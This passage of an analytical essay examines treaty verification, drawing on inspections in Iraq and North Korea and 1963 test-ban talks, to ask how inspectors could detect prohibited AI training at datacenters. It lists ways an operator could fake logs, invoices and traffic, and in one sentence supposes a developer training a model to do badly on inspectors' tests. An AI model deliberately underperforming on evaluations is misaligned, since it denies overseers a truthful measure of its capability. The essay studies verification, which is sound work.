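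The packaging was also wrong for hospitals, which normally buy medium in packs of up to a kilogram because it spoils quickly once opened. These shipments came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. UNSCOM found about 22 tonnes still in storage. Iraq said it had sent the other 17 tonnes to provincial hospitals, where rioters had destroyed all of it and the paperwork after the Gulf War. It presented documents to support its account of the deliveries, then admitted that officials had "recreated" the documents.

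UNSCOM also listed features of Al Hakam that an animal-feed plant would not need. Iraq had designed an elaborate air-filtration system for the animal house, which it said would prevent the spread of animal diseases. A potential supplier told UNSCOM that Iraq had ordered a similar system for a laboratory building. Iraq denied this and said it had lost the page of the plans showing the building's ventilation. Iraq had also falsified a certificate for a fermenter, naming a different site as the destination.

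The false certificate is good evidence of deception. The design features deserve less weight than the growth medium, because inspectors had judged the same factory both too poorly contained for weapons work and too well protected for animal feed. The growth medium purchase is much harder to explain innocently, because the medium spoils and the amount bought was two centuries' supply.

### How suspicion became proof

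Even with all this evidence, UNSCOM reported in April 1995 only that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had made biological agents for weapons. By June, other governments had supplied more documents, but UNSCOM's *Ninth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995) repeated that phrase.

On July 1, Iraq admitted it had produced large quantities of two biological agents at Al Hakam but denied putting them into weapons. UNMOVIC attributes the admission to pressure from inspectors investigating the growth medium. Iraq also wanted sanctions to end, and had offered to address the biological question if it thought the prospects of that were good.

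Hussein Kamel, the general who had long overseen the weapons programs, left for Jordan on August 7, so his defection cannot explain the July admission. Iraq disclosed more after he left. On August 17, it withdrew the written declaration it had submitted less than two weeks earlier and admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. Three days later, an Iraqi general directed UNSCOM's chairman to a farm that he said had belonged to Kamel. A locked chicken house there held more than half a million pages of documents, mostly about the nuclear program.

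UNSCOM cautioned in its October 1995 report that the new account of the biological program rested solely on Iraq's declarations and still needed verification. Physical confirmation came in 1996, when samples from dump sites at Al Hakam contained elevated levels of anthrax spores. Fragments of destroyed weapons contained DNA from the bacteria that cause anthrax and botulism.

The growth medium had discredited Iraq's explanation but did not show where the missing 17 tonnes had gone. The inspectors learned from Iraq's admission what had happened and where to look, and the samples then gave them evidence that did not depend on Iraq's word.

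A foreign company had built another of the inspected sites, a plant at Al Dawrah, near Baghdad, to make vaccine against foot-and-mouth disease. From November 1990 to mid-January 1991, Iraq used the plant's fermenters to make about 5,400 liters of concentrated botulinum toxin. Inspectors who visited over the next four years knew the plant could make such agents, but they saw no changes to its original design and judged it legitimate. They did not take extensive samples until Iraq confessed. A government that took over a commercial datacenter for two months of prohibited training would leave even less evidence.

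### A cover story with a real product

After 1991, the Al Hakam factory made real animal feed. According to UNMOVIC's *The Biological Weapons Programme*, the factory produced 9.8 tonnes from brewery waste in 1993, and researchers at the University of Baghdad confirmed that another of its products was suitable for chickens. It also made 40 to 50 tonnes a year of a powder containing bacteria that kill crop pests. In 1995, Iraq admitted that making the feed was a cover to save the buildings and equipment from destruction.

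The factory did make feed, but its economics gave inspectors grounds to doubt the civilian explanation. The largest fermenter under development would have produced about 500 tonnes of feed a year, while the factory's director put Iraq's needs at 200,000 tonnes or more. The military-industrial commission that controlled the factory took most of the pesticide and resold it to the Ministry of Agriculture. Farmers disliked the pesticide, and in July 1995 a laboratory elsewhere in Iraq found that the batches it tested killed less than a quarter of the larvae.

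A poor product may only mean that a factory is badly run. UNSCOM found that the bacteria in the pesticide lacked the gene for the protein that kills insects, which seemed to show that the pesticide was a sham. UNMOVIC later pointed out that the bacteria could have lost the gene during production. One colony still had the gene, and UNSCOM had not sampled the original stock.

The accounts for the growth medium never balanced. UNSCOM (1999) calculated that at least 520 kilograms of yeast extract, one ingredient, were still missing, enough for 26,000 liters of anthrax spores, or more than three times what Iraq had declared. But Iraq had calculated how much medium it used from its estimates of how much agent it had made, and few documents supported either figure. UNMOVIC later concluded that Iraq appeared to have destroyed all its bulk agents in 1991. A verifier of AI training could likewise correctly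 find that an operator's account is false but misjudge how much training it conceals.

### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

North Korea had frozen its plutonium program under the 1994 Agreed Framework with the United States, and building a new graphite reactor would have violated that agreement. In 1998 American officials suspected that a huge underground complex at Kumchang-ri, northwest of Yongbyon, was for nuclear work. A South Korean opposition lawmaker said it would hold reactors and a reprocessing plant. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Kumchangni*, he cited the elite engineers, the electric wiring and a dam as proof that the site was nuclear. North Korea said the site was for national security and denied any nuclear purpose, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research group.

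North Korea agreed in March 1999 to let Americans into the site, and the United States promised a step toward better relations. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reproduces much of the State Department's account of the visit. A team of fourteen went in May, crossed the tunnels repeatedly at its own pace and measured every underground area of the main complex. Almost all the tunnels were still bare rock, and the team found no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment there.

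Technical experts who reviewed the measurements concluded that the complex held no reactor or reprocessing plant, finished or under construction. Its size and layout made it unsuitable for a plutonium reactor, especially one like Yongbyon's, and it was not well designed for reprocessing either. The experts added that North Korea could adapt it with substantial modifications. The United States therefore found no violation "at present", and a second team found the tunnels unchanged a year later, according to the *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

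It is hard to see how workers could have removed a reactor's foundations, shielding and cooling pipes and left unfinished rock, although the Arms Control Association mentioned lingering questions about whether North Korea had moved something.

The visitors could reject the suspicion without learning what the tunnels were for, because measurements showed that the site lacked the necessary capability. Inspectors could clear a suspected datacenter just as firmly if they found an empty hall. But if they found 10,000 working AI chips, they would be in the same position as the inspectors at Al Hakam and would need to know how the operator had used the chips.

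### What the operator's claim predicts

If a claim about a datacenter's use is true, there should be other evidence of that use. If the site serves customers, there should be users, payments from them, data passing in and out, and logs of their requests. If it runs scientific simulations, there should be researchers with accounts, projects that applied for computing time, and results. An operator could fake some of this evidence more easily than the rest.

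| Evidence | How an operator could fake it | Who else may have a record |
|---|---|---|
| Service logs | Have a model write the requests | Customers who kept copies |
| Invoices and contracts | Write them afterward, or sell to a company it controls | Banks, tax authorities, customers' auditors |
| Outside traffic | Send meaningless data to another server | Network carriers |
| Lists of projects and users | Write them afterward | Universities, funding agencies, foreign collaborators |
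| Scientific results | Use results from another computer | Journals, public archives, forecasters who received them on a known date |

The operator's logs are the weakest evidence, because a language model can produce millions of realistic conversations for very little money. Payments are harder to fake if the customers are real companies with accounts of their own. A carrier's records show how much data left the site and when, but encryption hides the contents. If the operator sent meaningless data to a server abroad, the carrier's records would be accurate but misleading.

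Outside records help only if the inspected state does not control the organizations that keep them. In some countries the bank, the carrier and the university all answer to the government. UNSCOM learned a great deal from foreign suppliers. One confirmed that Iraq had tried to order virulent strains of anthrax, which Iraq flatly denied. The equivalent for a datacenter would be a customer, bank or research partner in another country.

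It also helps to get outside records before questioning the operator. UNSCOM found that Iraq mostly disclosed new facts about its missiles when it could tell that the inspectors already had information from elsewhere. A verifier could ask an operator for its customer list before revealing which payments it had seen, then check whether the operator had omitted or added anyone.

The records should also match the size of the site. Suppose that a datacenter with 10,000 chips claims to sell answers, that each chip can produce 1,000 tokens a second, and that customers pay $1 per million tokens. The price is only illustrative. In ninety days, the site could produce and sell this much:

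10,000 chips × 1,000 tokens per second × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 78 trillion tokens, or $78 million

If banks could confirm payments of only $8 million, sales would account for about a tenth of the site's capacity. Similarly, forty scientific projects that each used 50,000 chip-hours would account for 2 million of the 21.6 million chip-hours available in that time.

These gaps would be weaker evidence than Iraq's missing growth medium, because seventeen tonnes of medium must have gone somewhere, while chip time can go unused and leave nothing to trace. The operator might have had few customers, given the service away or used it within the company. But if power records showed that the chips had been busy throughout, the operator would need to say who had used the other nine tenths.

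The records also have to cover the period when the suspected training would have happened. Al Hakam's feed production was real in 1993, but it could not explain what the factory had done in 1990. Similarly, an operator could finish a prohibited run in the spring and open a genuine chatbot service in the summer. By autumn, the service would have real customers and invoices, but none from the spring, when the run took place.

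Some lawful sites would fail such tests. Scientific papers often appear a year or more after the computation, so a new research center may have few published results. A classified site would have almost no outside records.

### Interviews and insider accounts

Once a verifier knows about a site, people who worked there may be able to explain what it did. At Al Hakam, their testimony was most useful for establishing the factory's purpose, which could not be determined from the equipment. Several sources told the Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, that the pesticide work had been a cover for keeping the factory's equipment and capability. Their account agrees with what Iraq itself admitted in 1995.

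Testimony can also explain a gap in the records. Iraq declared that it had lost about 700 kilograms of peptone, another growth medium. It said thieves had taken most of it from a school where the factory had stored it during the war. UNSCOM suspected Iraq had chosen the figure to make its accounts balance, and had reason to think the school had never held any growth medium. An insider later told the Iraq Survey Group that Iraq had used about 550 kilograms of the peptone to make anthrax it never declared.

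The insider's account and UNSCOM's doubts support each other, except that UNSCOM had associated peptone with a different agent, the bacterium that causes gas gangrene. Without production records or samples, the account remains a plausible explanation of the missing peptone.

Witnesses also have their own interests. After Kamel defected, Iraqi officials said that he had ordered technicians to hide information from the inspectors without telling the country's senior leaders. This account suited those leaders because it put the blame on Kamel. If he did give the order, the technicians' earlier interviews were poor evidence. A former employee who has left the country can speak more freely, but may exaggerate in the hope of asylum or money.

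Inspectors at a datacenter should ask for details they can check. An engineer who worked on a long training run would probably remember when it started, which failures interrupted it and where the team kept the saved weights. Staff who really ran a service for customers would probably remember its outages, and customers abroad may have recorded the dates. Inspectors could also interview employees separately and compare their answers.

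They should also ask how each witness knows what they claim. A technician who replaced broken chips may not know what the chips were computing. The engineer who wrote the training code may have worked in another city and never learned which building it ran in.

### What a recovered model adds

Suppose that an insider hands over the model itself. This is evidence that somebody carried out a training run, and inspectors can begin to estimate its size. A model's weights are also called parameters, and the usual figure of about six operations per weight for each training token gives the total:

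training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the result is:

6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The example site, with 10,000 H100-equivalents, would need about 104 days for this.

Inspectors can count the parameters in the model file, but the file does not contain the number of tokens the model was trained on. Training changes the parameters' values but not their number, so at two bytes per parameter the file would be about 800 gigabytes however long the training had lasted. The table shows how much this matters.

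| Training tokens for a model with 400 billion parameters | Training compute | Proposed limits it would exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP | None of the three below |
| 4 trillion | 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 |
| 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^24 and 10^25 |
| 420 trillion | 1.01 × 10^27 FLOP | 10^24, 10^25 and 10^27 |

Inspectors could dismiss the first row if the model performed well, since a model of this size trained on so little text would fall far short of its potential. The last row is implausible because it would require more text than developers normally have. The likely range between them still includes values above and below a 10^25 limit.

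Counting all of a model's parameters can overestimate the compute used to train it. The formula should count only the weights that the model uses for each token, which in Llama 4 Maverick are about 17 billion of 400 billion. Training such a model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a twentieth of the first estimate. Inspectors would therefore need the model's configuration as well as its weights.

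The formula also leaves out failed runs and the answers that a model generates during reinforcement learning, which a treaty might count.

Purchasing records would help less with the missing number than they did at Al Hakam. Fifteen trillion tokens of text take up about 60 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. Training does not use up the text, so a developer can train on it several times, and can also copy it.

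Inspectors could test what the model can do and compare it with models whose training compute they know. A very capable model is unlikely to have been trained with only a tiny amount of compute. But developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same amount of compute. Suppose the model performs like others trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but its developer's methods may have been up to five times as efficient. Its training could then have taken as little as 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which a limit of 10^25 would permit. The developer could also have taught a smaller model to imitate a larger one, or trained the model to do badly on the inspectors' tests.

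The spores at Al Hakam connected the anthrax to the factory, but a model carries no such trace of where it was trained. The insider might have copied the file from a server that only ran the model, and the dates on a file are easy to change. The model's answers give a limited check on when it was trained. If it can describe an event in March without looking it up, some of its training must have happened after that event. This could show that training continued after a treaty took effect, but the later training might have been a small update to a much older model.

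The operator may also have downloaded a published model and trained it further, since the weights of many models are public. Inspectors could compare the recovered weights with published ones, because a lightly modified copy stays numerically close to the original. A close match would mean that most of the computation probably took place elsewhere, perhaps lawfully and before the treaty existed.

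Files that developers keep only for training would be stronger evidence that the run took place at the site. The usual training methods store two extra numbers for every weight, which record how it has been changing. For a model with 400 billion weights, these numbers can exceed 3 terabytes. A service that only answers customers has no use for them, so finding them on the site's drives would seriously undermine a claim that the site ran only inference. The operator could still say that a customer had stored them there after training the model somewhere else, and inspectors would then have to ask that customer.

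## How much evidence is enough, and who decides

Records, witnesses and recovered files can make it seem more or less likely that a state broke a treaty, but they rarely remove all doubt. Governments usually decide how much doubt is acceptable. The governments on the IAEA's board, for example, found Syria in non-compliance although the agency had called the building only "very likely" a reactor. Governments judging a rival's datacenter would have their own interests in the outcome.

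### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Underground tests were the hardest to verify, because seismographs could detect and locate a tremor but often could not show whether an earthquake or an explosion had caused it. The Western governments therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some unidentified tremors.

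Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev thought three visits a year were enough and regarded any more as spying, according to the *Summary of Print Volume VII* from the US State Department's Office of the Historian. By April the Western governments had reduced their request from about twenty visits to seven, as they told Khrushchev in a letter reproduced in the same office's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*.

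American officials had no agreed method for choosing the number of inspections. William Foster, the head of the US disarmament agency, expected 40 or 50 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union and thought intelligence might explain as many as half of them. He considered six inspections acceptable, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the File* (1963). Defense Secretary Robert McNamara put the number of events at about 60 and was satisfied with six to ten inspections, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963). The negotiator Arthur Dean had used a ratio of one inspection for every five events, which gave twelve inspections for 60 events and twenty for 100. Dean (1963) gave no reason for this ratio in his letter, in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*.

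A simple calculation shows how much difference the number made. Suppose that the Soviet Union secretly carried out six tests in a year and that inspectors chose among the unidentified events at random. With 60 events and three inspections, the probability of missing all six tests would be:

54/60 × 53/59 × 52/58 ≈ 72 percent

The inspectors would therefore have a 28 percent chance of visiting at least one test site. The second column gives the results if intelligence had explained half of the events.

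| Inspections a year | Chance of visiting a test site, 60 events | Chance of visiting a test site, 30 events |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | 50% |
| 7 | 54% | 83% |
| 10 | 68% | 93% |

Better intelligence would have improved the Soviet offer almost as much as raising the quota to seven. But the table cannot show whether a 50 percent chance of discovery would have deterred the Soviet Union, or whether the United States should have accepted those odds. Its figures also hold only if inspectors in the right place would find proof, which the American officials doubted.

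They also disagreed about how much an undetected test would matter. Foster's staff thought the Soviet Union might get away with one small test or a few, but not with a useful series. John McCone, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), thought careful planners could spread a series over several places, escape detection and learn something of military value. Dean objected to a small quota of inspections because the United States would always want to keep one in reserve, so two or three a year would amount to only one.

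In July Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground.

Daley describes both three and seven as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. He draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which shows how opponents of a test ban used a real technical weakness. A bomb exploded in a large underground cavity produces a weaker tremor. Opponents assumed such cavities would be easy to dig and conceal, while supporters stressed the difficulty. Opponents of an AI treaty could likewise present every imaginable way of hiding a training run as proof that verification is impossible.

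In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon warn against building verification around worst cases. The more harm a technology could do, the harder governments find it to leave the worst case out of their planning. The warning matters for AI because no inspectorate could rule out every hidden container of chips. Foster's distinction between a single test and a useful series suggests a better standard, which is whether the verifier would probably detect a violation large enough to matter.

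### The trade-off between access and secrecy

Khrushchev's fear of spies was an instance of a general problem. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, analyze it with a model of two states, one of which might secretly arm while the other monitors it. The inspected state has to be open enough for the monitor to detect cheating. But openness also reveals things that would help the monitor in a war or an arms race. An agreement is possible only if:

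least openness that deters cheating ≤ greatest openness that is safe for the inspected state

Leaving aside the lower value that the model gives to future benefits, monitoring deters cheating if:

chance of exposure × reward for complying ≥ chance of success × gain from success − cost of trying

In the model, a successful attempt always becomes known, because a state with a new weapon wants its rivals to know. Suppose an attempt has a 20 percent chance of succeeding in a given period, and monitors have a 30 percent chance of detecting one that has not succeeded. The chance of exposure is then 20 percent plus 30 percent of the remaining 80, or 44 percent. A state with a prohibited AI model might prefer to use it in secret. If success did not expose the state, the chance of exposure would depend on the monitors alone and fall to 30 percent, so an agreement would need more intrusive monitoring.

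Coe and Vaynman test the argument on several periods of history. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it under construction. They reached no such agreement on aircraft, since a civilian factory could quickly switch to making bombers. Inspections might have helped, but the British Admiralty feared they would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

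According to Daley, better analysis can make this trade-off worse. A datacenter might report only its total computation each month. One figure reveals little, but a long series could show how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable its chips are. Combined with data on power use, hiring and chip deliveries, the series might show when the next model was due. The inspected state would also have to consider what future software could extract from data it had already handed over. It might then supply less, which would leave its rival with more doubt and a reason to demand more access.

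This spiral is plausible, but Daley gives no example of one caused by better analysis, which could also have the opposite effect. Coe and Vaynman say satellites made the first US-Soviet limits on long-range missiles possible because each side could check the other without entering its bases. Software that extracts more information from satellite images would similarly reduce the need for access, but if it could also extract more from an operator's own reports, those reports would become more dangerous to provide.

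### Narrow questions and joint tests

One response is to ask the inspected state for less access. When the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating over intermediate-range missiles, the American government proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, but later concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty instead let each side watch the gate of a single missile factory. At the Soviet factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. Negotiators knew that some violations might go undetected, but they thought the arrangement would catch enough of them.

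At a datacenter, the equivalent would be to ask only whether any training run had exceeded 10^25 FLOP, not what the model was for or how its developer had built it. Hashes and cryptographic proofs may eventually let an operator answer without handing over its weights or code. Daley would also require filterability, his term for the inspected state's ability to check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. He acknowledges that researchers have measured information leakage in only six narrow tasks, and that no rule on inspectors can control what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

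Rivals can also test the instruments together before they negotiate limits. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods that became part of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. American and Soviet scientists also held two joint verification experiments, the first at the Nevada Test Site. Daley recommends much shorter rounds for AI, with agreed assumptions about how a state might cheat, disclosed funding and independent repetition of the results. Such tests could measure how often a detector misses training, but governments would still have to decide how many misses they could accept.

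The nuclear record gives some reason to think secrecy need not prevent an agreement. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases. The strongest inspection systems all followed weaker ones, which let governments learn that the risks were tolerable. Those systems have had no known major failures, although undiscovered violations would not appear in that record.

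### Different standards for different decisions

A verifier should need less evidence to request a visit than to declare a violation, and a government should need still more before it imposes sanctions or uses force. Decision theory gives a simple rule for the minimum probability of guilt:

probability needed = harm of acting wrongly ÷ (harm of acting wrongly + harm of wrongly holding back)

If an unnecessary inspection does one unit of harm and a missed investigation does nineteen, the verifier should request access whenever the probability of prohibited training exceeds 1 ÷ 20, or 5 percent. The figures in the table are illustrative.

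| Decision | Who might make it | Main harm if the state is innocent | Harm of acting wrongly : harm of wrongly holding back | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request access | Inspectorate | Disruption and exposed secrets | 1 : 19 | 5% |
| Declare non-compliance | Board of member states | A false accusation and a weaker treaty | 3 : 1 | 75% |
| Impose severe penalties or use force | Governments or the UN Security Council | Economic damage, deaths or war | 19 : 1 | 95% |

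A government that believed a hidden model could cause a catastrophe would use a very different ratio in the last row. If it thought holding back would do a hundred times as much harm as a mistaken attack, the rule would justify attacking at a probability of 1 percent. Panda warns against this kind of worst-case reasoning. The calculation also assumes that the attack would prevent the catastrophe, but bombing a datacenter does not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere. An urgent inspection or a temporary shutdown might prevent as much harm while causing far less.

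States do not always take these steps in order. Israel bombed al-Kibar more than three years before the IAEA reached its conclusion.

False alarms are another reason to separate the decisions. Suppose that a treaty covers 1,000 lawful datacenters and 10 that are carrying out prohibited runs. The verifier can set its alarm to be more or less sensitive, with these illustrative results:

| Alarm setting | Lawful sites flagged | Prohibited runs flagged | Prohibited runs missed | Chance that a flagged site is guilty |
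|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 100 | 9 | 1 | 8% |
| Moderate | 10 | 7 | 3 | 41% |
| Strict | 1 | 4 | 6 | 80% |

The verifier would do better to inspect all 109 sites flagged at the sensitive setting than to treat every alarm as a violation or wait for the strict alarm before requesting access. Treating every alarm as a violation would falsely accuse the operators of 100 lawful sites, and waiting would let six prohibited runs continue without an investigation. If inspections cleared 99 of the lawful sites and confirmed eight of the nine prohibited runs, nine suspects would remain, of which eight would be guilty. This works only if whatever caused the false alarms does not also mislead the inspectors.

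False accusations also weaken a state's reason to comply. Coe and Vaynman note that more frequent false alarms make an agreement harder to sustain, because a state may be punished even if it keeps its promises.

Governments can also be too slow to make an accusation. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group, argues that US officials are reluctant to call out violations because they want to protect the arms-control process. This argument fits an episode in June 1963, when Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, discussed how to limit the damage if news leaked of suspicious events near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, according to the Office of the Historian. But American presidents have also accused too readily, as Reagan did over a testing treaty that neither side had yet ratified. A government's interest in keeping or ending a treaty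 can therefore make it too slow or too quick to accuse.

### Refused access, missing logs and wiped sites

Refusing an inspection is evidence of guilt only to the extent that guilty operators refuse more often than innocent ones. Suppose the verifier puts the probability of a prohibited run at 10 percent and expects 90 percent of guilty operators to refuse. If only 5 percent of innocent operators would refuse at a commercial site, a refusal there raises the probability to 67 percent. At a classified site, where perhaps 45 percent of innocent operators would refuse, a refusal raises it to only 18 percent.

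Iraq shows what can happen when governments ignore the possibility that a state is refusing inspections to protect other secrets. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction, yet it continued to obstruct inspections of presidential palaces and of the office that protected Saddam Hussein. That office had also hidden the weapons programs, so inspectors had good reason to investigate it. But the United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq was protecting the regime and that senior American officials misread its refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. Syria also refused access, citing military secrecy, but it was hiding a nuclear project.

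An operator that refuses to admit foreign engineers may be protecting lawful secrets. The verifier can learn more by offering a narrower inspection, in which a mutually trusted instrument reports only whether a training run exceeded the limit. If the operator refuses that too, protecting lawful secrets becomes a less convincing explanation. The state might still fear that the instrument contains a hidden transmitter, so the verifier should first let the state examine a duplicate.

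Logs can be missing for innocent reasons, because operators routinely delete old records to save space and equipment fails. A gap should count for more if the treaty required the operator to keep those records, if other systems at the site kept working, or if the deletion followed a request to see them. Erasing all the data at a site just before an inspection is stronger evidence that somebody wanted to hide something, but it does not show what, and it also destroys evidence that could have cleared the operator.

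A treaty can avoid some of this guesswork by making non-cooperation itself a breach, much as a declaration rule makes failure to report a datacenter a breach. Panda notes that failing to submit to IAEA safeguards already counts as non-compliance. An AI treaty could require operators to keep logs for two years, admit inspectors within 48 hours and leave equipment untouched after a request. The verifier could then prove a breach from the dates, without knowing what the chips had computed.

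If refusing inspectors access carried a much lighter penalty than prohibited training, a guilty state would refuse. If both carried the same penalty, a state with lawful secrets might have to choose between exposing them and being treated as if it had cheated. The treaty could let such a state propose another way to answer the inspectors' question. The state would be in breach if it neither admitted the inspectors nor offered a workable alternative by a deadline.

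### Who should inspect

In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari compared 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database of arms-control agreements kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an institution about 47 percent of the time. Mutual inspections would be hard to organize among hundreds of states, and an accused state may find it harder to dismiss an independent body's finding as political.

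Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties. But the database's seven bans on concealment all come from two-party treaties, as do its ten promises not to interfere with another state's satellites and other national means of surveillance. A broad AI treaty would need to combine provisions that states have usually put in separate treaties.

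An international inspectorate also needs the trust of both sides. Coe and Vaynman point out that a third party could in principle see everything and report only whether a state had complied. But a state may fear that the inspectors will favor its rival or include spies. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) argues that countries with leading AI companies have a conflict of interest, since they could go easy on their own companies or learn from rivals' methods. It proposes that Australia help build a verification system, but concedes that China is unlikely to regard an American ally as neutral.

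*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores the strength of verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The score combines six features, including how many methods inspectors can use, how deep their access goes and whether inspections happen automatically. Strategic-arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia scored highest, with 59 for START I and 57 for New START. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but Wan and colleagues think political conditions better explain the exceptions. Each superpower could demand strict checks on the other because both wanted them.

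These scores depend on weights that the researchers chose, and they measure what a treaty allows, not how often it catches cheating. The Antarctic Treaty scored only 17, although it gives inspectors access to every station at any time. The scores are more useful for comparing treaty designs than for predicting whether one would work.

Requests for special inspections have a poor record. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that states tend not to use them against a violator with a powerful protector. They propose continuous monitoring of datacenters, with unusual readings automatically triggering an inspection. No government would have to make an accusation first, but governments would still have to agree on the trigger in advance. At the sensitive setting in the earlier example, inspectors would visit 100 lawful sites. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more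 than 1,300 facilities, so the number of visits seems manageable if operators can tolerate the disruption.

Staffing might be harder. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A treaty organization that could not hire such engineers would depend on experts from the companies and governments it was supposed to check.

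### Proof that comes too late

A verifier of AI training might have only days to act, whereas spies could report a new battleship years before it was ready to sail. The example site would reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, and a site ten times as large would reach it in about three. If an alarm sounded in the run's first hour, and inspectors took a week to review it, ten days to negotiate entry and two weeks to examine the records, they would finish after 31 days, two days after the example site reached that total.

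Copying a trained model takes much less time than training it. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could send an 800-gigabyte model file to another country in about 11 minutes. Daley therefore writes that detecting a run only after the model has been trained and copied gives the other side "information, not a warning". To get a warning, a regime would need evidence during training and a quick way to challenge a suspicious run.

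A treaty could also allow inspectors to suspend a suspicious job while they investigate. Because this is easier to reverse than a penalty, it could require less evidence than a finding of non-compliance. If a chip rents for an illustrative $2 an hour, stopping 10,000 chips for ten days would cost:

10,000 chips × 240 hours × $2 = $4.8 million

The treaty organization could compensate the operator if the run turned out to be lawful. The suspension would need a short time limit, because a rival could otherwise use repeated complaints to delay the operator's work.

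Late proof could still justify sanctions or more intrusive monitoring, and the prospect of either might deter other states. Daley suggests gradually escalating responses, such as extra inspections or suspended access to markets. These measures could penalize a violation but could not ensure that the state had deleted every copy of the model.
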